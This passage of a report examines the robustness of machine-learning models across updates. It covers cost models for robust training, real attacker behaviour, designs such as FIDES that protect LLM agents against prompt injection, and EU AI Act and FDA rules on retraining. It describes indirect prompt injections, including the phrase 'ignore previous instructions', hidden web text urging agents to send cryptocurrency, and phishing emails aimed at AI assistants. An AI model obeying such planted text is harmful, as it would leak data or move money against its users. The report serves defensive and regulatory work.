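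In the first example, rejecting the update saves 30 inputs and gives up 70. The update is worth releasing unless each loss does more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much harm as each gain prevents. A loss may well matter more than a gain, since criminals already have the old malware and only need to send it again. It may matter less if the threat has died out or a signature still catches it.

The right limit also depends on how fast the inputs change. An image classifier that checks parts on a production line may receive much the same images for years, so its owner can reject any update that gets a known case wrong where the old model got it right. A malware vendor faces many new families every month. It can allow no flips on a short list of dangerous, active threats, but if it applies the same rule to every old file, its detector will fall behind new malware.

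## Should the model be robust, or the system around it?

Making a model robust costs money and usually lowers its accuracy, and any update can undo part of the work. An organisation can instead protect the system around the model, for example by limiting what the model's output can trigger. Such limits work well when the harm comes from an action that other software can block, but they help much less with a malware or fraud detector, because the detector's output is itself the protection.

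### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations have no immediate need for robust models. They compare expected costs. An ordinary model has accuracy A, and a robust one has the lower accuracy A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. The expected cost per input is then

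Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the robust model is cheaper only when

z < pA

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. To be worth using, the robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of less than one percentage point. The robust image models that Bunzel compared lost 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, so they would not be worth using under these assumptions.

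Robust training also costs more. If it adds D to the cost of each input, it is justified only when an error costs more than D / (pA − z). An extra $500,000 spread over 100 million inputs adds half a cent to each. If the robust model in the example loses 0.5 points of accuracy, an error then has to cost more than $1.11. If z is larger than pA, robust training isn't justified however much an error costs.

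Raff and colleagues concede that equal costs are unrealistic. A bank can often recover a loan it should not have made to an honest customer, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. With unequal costs, the condition becomes

z < pcₐA / ((1 − p)cₙ + pcₐ)

In the same example, a loss of 3.5 points is worthwhile if an error caused by an attacker costs at least about 3.8 times as much as an ordinary one. For a loss of 17.5 points, the threshold is about 22 times. The actual ratio at many banks could exceed both thresholds. But attacks on ordinary models often fail. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, and at that rate the first threshold rises from 3.8 to about 14.

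The answer therefore depends on numbers that few organisations have. Raff and colleagues recommend estimating p by having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If the experts find no attacks in a sample of 3,000, and would have recognised any that were there, the organisation can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%.

### Cheaper protections and their exceptions

Raff and colleagues also conclude that the main threat to an average company is evasion by attackers with limited knowledge. They consider white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, an intruder who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record. They regard poisoning as unrealistic and think existing privacy methods can solve the theft of training data.

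Their view of poisoning looks too optimistic after the campaigns against Gmail and VirusTotal. One of their remedies is digitally signing every training example and its label. Like a hash, a signature reveals later tampering but not poison already in a file when it arrived.

Raff and colleagues support their argument with eight case studies. In the most expensive, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They recommend in-person registration and cryptographic keys instead of a better face-recognition model. In another case, researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages. Copying the whole service would require repeating this more than 5,000 times, so a thief might as well build a new one.

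They thought a robust model should be part of the remedy in only two cases. One was a company that had left its face-recognition data and code open to anyone through a badly configured web service. The other was Cylance, the malware detector that researchers fooled by adding text strings. Antivirus companies sell to home users, so attackers can study their own copy of the product for as long as they like.

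The cases show that cheaper protections often exist, but the cases are poor evidence of how rare attacks are. Raff and colleagues chose them mainly from a public list. They left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, and events without detailed reports.

They do recommend robust models for the riskiest uses at governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also expect attacks on models to become the easiest option for criminals if companies improve only their other defences. Even companies that can wait should therefore include robustness in their long-term plans.

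### How real attackers behave

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers study attacks that criminals rarely need. It reviews all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and only 20% experimented on real systems.

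Real systems have several layers of defence. Facebook's protection against spam first checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, and then for unusual behaviour such as very fast posting. A final layer then examines the content, and only this layer uses the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, which makes it hard to find a weakness by trial and error.

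The 100 evasive phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe also come from this study. The most common trick, on 25 pages, was to change the style of the company's name. Another 23 pages had a blurred logo. But the researchers looked only at pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so they would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confident. They also acknowledge that they cannot prove how the attackers made the pages.

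Skilled people can fool a model without using gradients. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and four teams succeeded with every page. The winners needed only 320 queries, but the work took two people 42 days. Another contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, said that calculating an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common.

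These findings are a good argument against focusing on tiny pixel changes, but a weaker one against robustness. A blurred logo is also an evasion that a good phishing detector should withstand, so its developer should include blurring, cropping and misspelt names in the perturbation set. The argument about cost also weakens as AI makes attack tools cheaper to build.

More recent evidence mostly concerns prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of them. Many injections were meant to protect content or detect AI visitors, and the most common one asked for random numbers. In tests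 with 13 models, small models given plain text obeyed up to 8% of the time, but the rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. A search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently, so it probably undercounts the most careful attackers.

Criminals are also trying indirect prompt injection. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. By October, Barracuda, another security company, had found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

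These reports are evidence of attempts but don't establish how much money anyone lost. They are still a reason not to estimate future risk from the few incidents recorded by 2022, when hardly any AI agents could send e-mails or make payments.

### Designs that assume a hijacked model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes take control of the model. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One example is an assistant that reads its user's e-mail and calendar and can send messages. Anyone who knows the user's e-mail address can send text that the assistant will read.

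The simplest protection is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. An assistant that only summarises e-mail doesn't need permission to send or delete it. David C recommends a stricter rule from an online discussion: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have only the permissions that person would have. A stranger can't search the user's mailbox, so an assistant reading a stranger's e-mail shouldn't be able to either. But then the assistant can't use older e-mails to answer a stranger's legitimate question.

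Developers can also separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant can commit to two steps, reading the calendar and e-mailing the boss, before it receives any calendar entries. A malicious entry then can't add a step, although it can change what the e-mail says. A stronger design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, uses two models. The first plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, while the second processes that text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the second model's results under names such as VAR1, which the first model can use without receiving the contents.

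Fixed rules in ordinary code can check each action before it happens. A rule might allow e-mails only to addresses within the company. This would stop a hijacked assistant from e-mailing secrets to an outsider, but the assistant could still e-mail a colleague and ask them to approve a suspicious request or ignore a security alert.

Asking the user to approve every e-mail would prevent many such attacks if the user read each one carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that careful review is harder through a voice interface, and that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has hidden in invisible characters.

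Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. At a 1% chance of success per independent attempt, a limit of ten attempts keeps the attacker's overall chance at about 10%. Attackers can get around a limit by using many accounts, so Facebook combines limits with a search for fake accounts. A limit on the assistant's actions, such as the number of e-mails it can send in an hour, also limits the damage from a successful attack.

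Monitoring can reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, and watching for failed attempts to use tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so these failures may be the first sign of one.

### What one such design stops and costs

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft that combines separation with fixed rules. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

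readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code checks the labels against the rules for that tool. One rule is that untrusted data must not have influenced the choice of a consequential action. Another is that everyone who receives information must be one of its permitted readers.

FIDES keeps the planning model's context trusted by storing untrusted text in variables that only an isolated model reads. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The isolated model reads the e-mails and may answer only "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", the isolated model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them. An attacker could still create a false meeting, but could not make the planner forward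 the mailbox, because the planner sees only the "yes" or "no", which can't contain that instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks and 36 attacker goals, mainly with GPT-4o. After they removed results they considered miscounted, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. FIDES let 21 through when its rules were switched off. Adding the rules to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but usually made it less useful than FIDES. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

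| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES reduced the completion rate from 84% to 50%. Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better.

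A better model can't recover all of the loss, because some tasks require the agent to do what the rules forbid. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES treats legitimate and malicious bills alike as untrusted text, so it blocks both payments. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depended on what the agent read. The yes-or-no answers might have helped with some of these, but the tested version did not include them.

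The attacks followed a fixed template, which would normally make a result of zero unconvincing, but this matters less here because the rules check labels, and an e-mail's wording cannot change its label. The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. A malicious e-mail can still make the isolated model write an empty or false summary, and Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only changed text in ways the rules allowed. Anyone who can see which tools the agent uses may also be able to infer some confidential information. If a developer wrongly labels a source as trusted, the rules will let its instructions through.

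### When the verdict is the protection

None of this works as well for a malware detector. Every file it examines is untrusted, and its job is to decide which ones the computer may run. FIDES can safely give a planner a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted text because the answer carries so little information. But a single wrong "benign" is all a malware author wants. A fraud detector has the same problem, because a criminal wants it to approve a payment.

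Other measures can still reduce the damage. A computer can run unfamiliar programs with few permissions, and a bank can hold large payments for a second check. These measures help because they don't rely on the model's verdict, but they also inconvenience honest users. If a bank checked every payment manually, it would hardly need a fraud detector.

In Anthropic's example, an e-mail with hidden instructions hijacks about ten of 1,000 assistants. A rule against e-mailing outside the company stops all ten from sending data out that way, whereas training that halves the attack's success rate still leaves five leaks. If a detector misses ten of 1,000 disguised programs, halving that rate prevents five infections, but no permission rule can identify which of the remaining programs the computer should refuse. The table compares what each measure can do in the two cases.

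| Measure | E-mail assistant | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what a hijacked assistant can do | Limits the damage from malware it misses |
| Separating untrusted input | Stops strangers' text from choosing actions | Little help, because it has to judge the file itself |
| Fixed rules | Block forbidden actions whatever the attack says | Block known malware, but often miss altered versions |
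| Human approval | Practical for occasional important actions | Practical only for a few doubtful files |
| Rate limits | Reduce the number of attempts | Little help if attackers can test their own copy |
| Monitoring | Can reveal attempts to misuse tools | Can reveal infections, often after some harm |
| Robust model | Reduces false summaries and misleading drafts | Main protection against disguised new malware |

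For the e-mail assistant, developers should start with permissions and fixed rules, then use a more robust model to reduce the harm that these can't prevent. For example, a user who relies on the assistant's summaries can still miss an urgent warning because a malicious e-mail contained instructions to leave it out. The more users act on the assistant's output, the more its security depends on the model's robustness, as a detector's does.

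For the malware detector, most of the effort should go into robustness to the changes that criminals actually make. But a robust detector that misses much more ordinary malware could leave customers worse off. A vendor can reduce that risk by running the robust detector alongside the ordinary one and blocking a file if either flags it, as it can with old and new versions during an update.

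## What do laws and standards require of a system that keeps changing?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to stay accurate and robust as they change. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act contains no measure of robustness. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring for loans, software that sorts CVs and AI used in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk systems. A malware detector would normally fall outside this class.

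### Article 15

*Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", so one good test before release is not enough. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

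High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers can use backups or fail-safe plans for this. A bank might send loan applications to its staff whenever the incoming data look wrong.

Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must also eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce the risk as far as possible. Credit scoring is prone to such loops because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of a certain group will default, the true figure is 8%, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. The bank refuses the whole group, so it never collects the data that would correct the error. If it instead lends to 50 randomly chosen members of the group each month, it can use a year's loans to estimate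 the default rate to within about two percentage points. The bank has to accept about 48 defaults and wait for the loans to run their course.

The last part of Article 15 requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

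### Accidents and attacks

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the Act treats protection against accidental threats as robustness and protection against deliberate threats as cybersecurity. Adversarial robustness, despite its name, therefore falls mainly under cybersecurity.

The history of the Act supports this reading. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI included resistance to attack in "technical robustness", as did a 2020 Commission white paper. The Commission first moved resistance to attack to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act. One of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that explain its purpose) still uses the older meaning of robustness.

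The AI Act's division between accidental robustness problems and deliberate cybersecurity threats conflicts with the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers both accidental and deliberate threats. If a faulty data feed reports every loan applicant's income as zero, this can be a cyber threat under the Cybersecurity Act but is a robustness problem under the AI Act. The AI Act also accepts certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence of cybersecurity, as far as they cover the requirements of Article 15. A bank with a certificate that covers faulty data feeds can't be sure whether the certificate also counts as evidence of robustness.

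The bank has to deal with both accidents and attacks in any case, so the conflict mostly affects how it proves compliance. But the required level may also differ. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as a stricter standard than the one for attacks, and suggest the reason is that providers have more control over accidents. This difference is strange for a learned system, because the same weakness can cause both kinds of failure. If a car misreads a road sign, the standard could depend on whether snow or a deliberately placed sticker obscured the sign.

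### Terms without a measure

The Act does not define "lifecycle", and elsewhere it uses "lifetime", which may or may not mean the same thing. It also doesn't define "consistent". Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistency could mean low variance in a measure such as robust accuracy:

Variance = (1/T) · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²

Here aₜ is the result for period t, ā is the average result and T is the number of periods. Variance is easy to calculate, but it penalises improvements as much as losses. If a model's robust accuracy is 70% in eleven months and 40% in the twelfth, the variance is 68.75 squared percentage points. It would be the same if the twelfth result were 100%. A model that always scores 20% has zero variance. A minimum level for every release would be closer to the purpose of the law.

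"Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues interpret the term as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. They propose testing whether a vulnerability is AI-specific by asking if it would disappear were the model replaced with fixed rules. In the recruitment example, fixed rules would not treat a sentence hidden in a CV as an instruction, so prompt injection is AI-specific. SQL injection through the payroll form would still be possible, so it is not AI-specific.

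Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most robustness research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. A system may still be vulnerable even if every component does well, since Evtimov and colleagues traced many vulnerabilities to the rules that combined several models' outputs.

The Act has a gap for general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build products. Providers of the most powerful ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues found no explicit requirement for these models to be robust to accidental changes. A lender that builds a high-risk system on such a model must therefore establish that robustness itself, though it may not know when the supplier changes the model.

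### What standards add

EU product laws usually leave technical details to harmonised standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but the law presumes that a company that follows them meets the requirements they cover. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that the standards planned for the AI Act are too general to provide the technical details for robustness.

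One paper says that a robustness claim needs to specify both "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes it should withstand. The answers depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. The paper compares two studies of image classifiers for diagnosing disease. One tested a kidney-cancer classifier with six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays. Neither test could have replaced the other, even though both used the same type of neural network and the same measure of performance.

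By late 2025, European standards bodies had adopted only one international standard on robustness. It covers only neural networks and gives an overview of methods for assessing their robustness. A bank whose credit model consists of decision trees would get little help from it.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms, with more detailed standards for each field. The detailed standards would list the changes that matter at each stage of a system's life. The standards bodies would also maintain a collection of recommended tests, and providers could propose additions. This would help with attacks that change faster than committees can revise a standard. But the proposed tests would be only informative until the next official update, and providers would have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass. Writing standards for many fields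 would also add work to a process that is already behind schedule.

CEN and CENELEC, which are responsible for the AI Act's standards, were supposed to finish them by April 2025 and later expected to finish in early 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cited the delay as a reason to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

ETSI, the third European standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC, has a separate baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223. It builds on a British code of practice and deals more directly with change. Developers have to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. Operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of drift or poisoning. The standard leaves open whether a routine monthly retraining is a "major" update. CEN and CENELEC, not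 ETSI, received the request for the AI Act's standards, so a company can't assume that following EN 304 223 is enough to comply with the Act.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring systems in use and planning for changes to them. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a minimum level of robustness for retrained models.

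### When an update needs a new assessment

Before selling or using a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" makes it legally a new system that needs a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains where the boundary lies. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre whose series on the subject had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A modification is substantial if

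the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, AND it affects compliance OR changes the system's intended purpose

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance, assessed them and documented them. The provider therefore has a reason to write a broad plan of permitted changes, so that fewer updates fall outside it, but an assessor can check little in a plan that permits almost any change.

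Schnurr describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which might slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. Changing the weights in the settings is also a doubtful case, because it can alter the risks without changing any code or training data. A customer who substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

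Schnurr recommends that official guidance list examples on both sides of the boundary, as existing EU guidance does for medical software. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, offers another approach, which is to consider whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes known attacks more likely. A robustness negative flip rate could be useful evidence for such a test.

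According to the Commission's general guide to product rules, a provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a substantial modification did not affect. But after retraining, a developer can rarely tell which aspects were unaffected without running the tests, so this may save little work.

A system can also get worse without any modification, because its surroundings change. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console. Article 15 does require consistent performance, whatever might cause it to vary, and the Act requires providers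 to monitor high-risk systems in use. But many agents are not high-risk under the Act, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's performance measures a poor fit for those that are.

### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed process for changes specified in advance. Manufacturers normally need new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

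Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

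The main difference from EU credit scoring is that the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan in advance, whereas a provider of credit-scoring software in the EU will assess its own system. Among the uses that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessors. A bank could still use the FDA's format, which would make it easier to show later that an update was planned.

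Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second model uses the first one's estimate to set its alarm threshold. The first model's provider then releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The distribution of estimates now differs from the one used to validate the alarm system, so the alarm system may start to miss emergencies even though nobody has altered it. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification. A plan should therefore include tests of the systems that use the model's outputs.

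### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The AI Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not alter the text of Article 15 or the rule on planned changes.

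It also copied into the AI Act an existing rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, which gives some providers a second way to prove cybersecurity. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness to accidents.

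Official guidance remains incomplete. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the Commission's draft guidelines covered only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties would come later. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. If it publishes then, credit-scoring companies will have three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

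Systems already in use when the duties take effect may be exempt for much longer, because the European Union will apply the duties to them only if their designs later undergo "significant changes". The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts. If it doesn't, a bank could put a model into service in November 2027 and retrain it every month for years without having to meet Article 15. The bank might avoid switching to a more robust design, because that would bring the system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

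### A credit-scoring model retrained every month

Suppose a bank builds a new model for consumer loans and puts it into service in January 2028. As the provider, the bank assesses the model and documents a plan for monthly retraining. Each release will use the same type of model, the same information about applicants and the most recent 36 months of loans. The plan sets a minimum accuracy for the whole population and for each demographic group.

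The plan also needs a robustness test. An applicant might move a debt from one credit card to another, which doesn't change their ability to repay but may change their score. The bank tests such changes on applicants whom the model correctly refuses, and allows at most 5% of them to gain approval. The bank also checks for poisoning, because a fraud ring could take out and repay many small loans so that the model learns to rate a certain kind of applicant as safe, then apply for large ones.

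The table applies the Act's definitions to several events. No authority can enforce these duties before December 2027, so the results are likely readings.

| Event | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The bank retrains the model, and it passes every test | Planned change, no new assessment |
| After retraining, 9% of the tested applicants can gain approval | Outside the plan: the bank should keep the old model, or reassess before release |
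| The bank adds shopping data from a new supplier | Probably substantial if it affects accuracy, bias or robustness |
| The bank lowers the score needed for approval | Unclear unless the plan covers it |
| The bank uses the scores to choose job applicants | New purpose, so a new assessment |
| The bank stops retraining, and accuracy falls | No modification, but the model may no longer meet Article 15 |

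The plan should compare each release with both last month's version and the version the bank originally assessed, because small permitted losses can add up. The bank should also keep the data, settings and test results for each release, so it can show an authority which changes it had planned.

Nolte and colleagues take "continuing to learn" to mean online learning, so the bank's monthly retraining may not legally count. The bank would then lack the specific exemption in Article 43(4), but the general definition of a substantial modification would still exclude planned changes. The specific duty on feedback loops might not apply either. The bank would still have good reason to look for such loops, because Nolte and colleagues argue that those affecting accuracy can breach the general requirement of consistent performance even when a model doesn't learn online.
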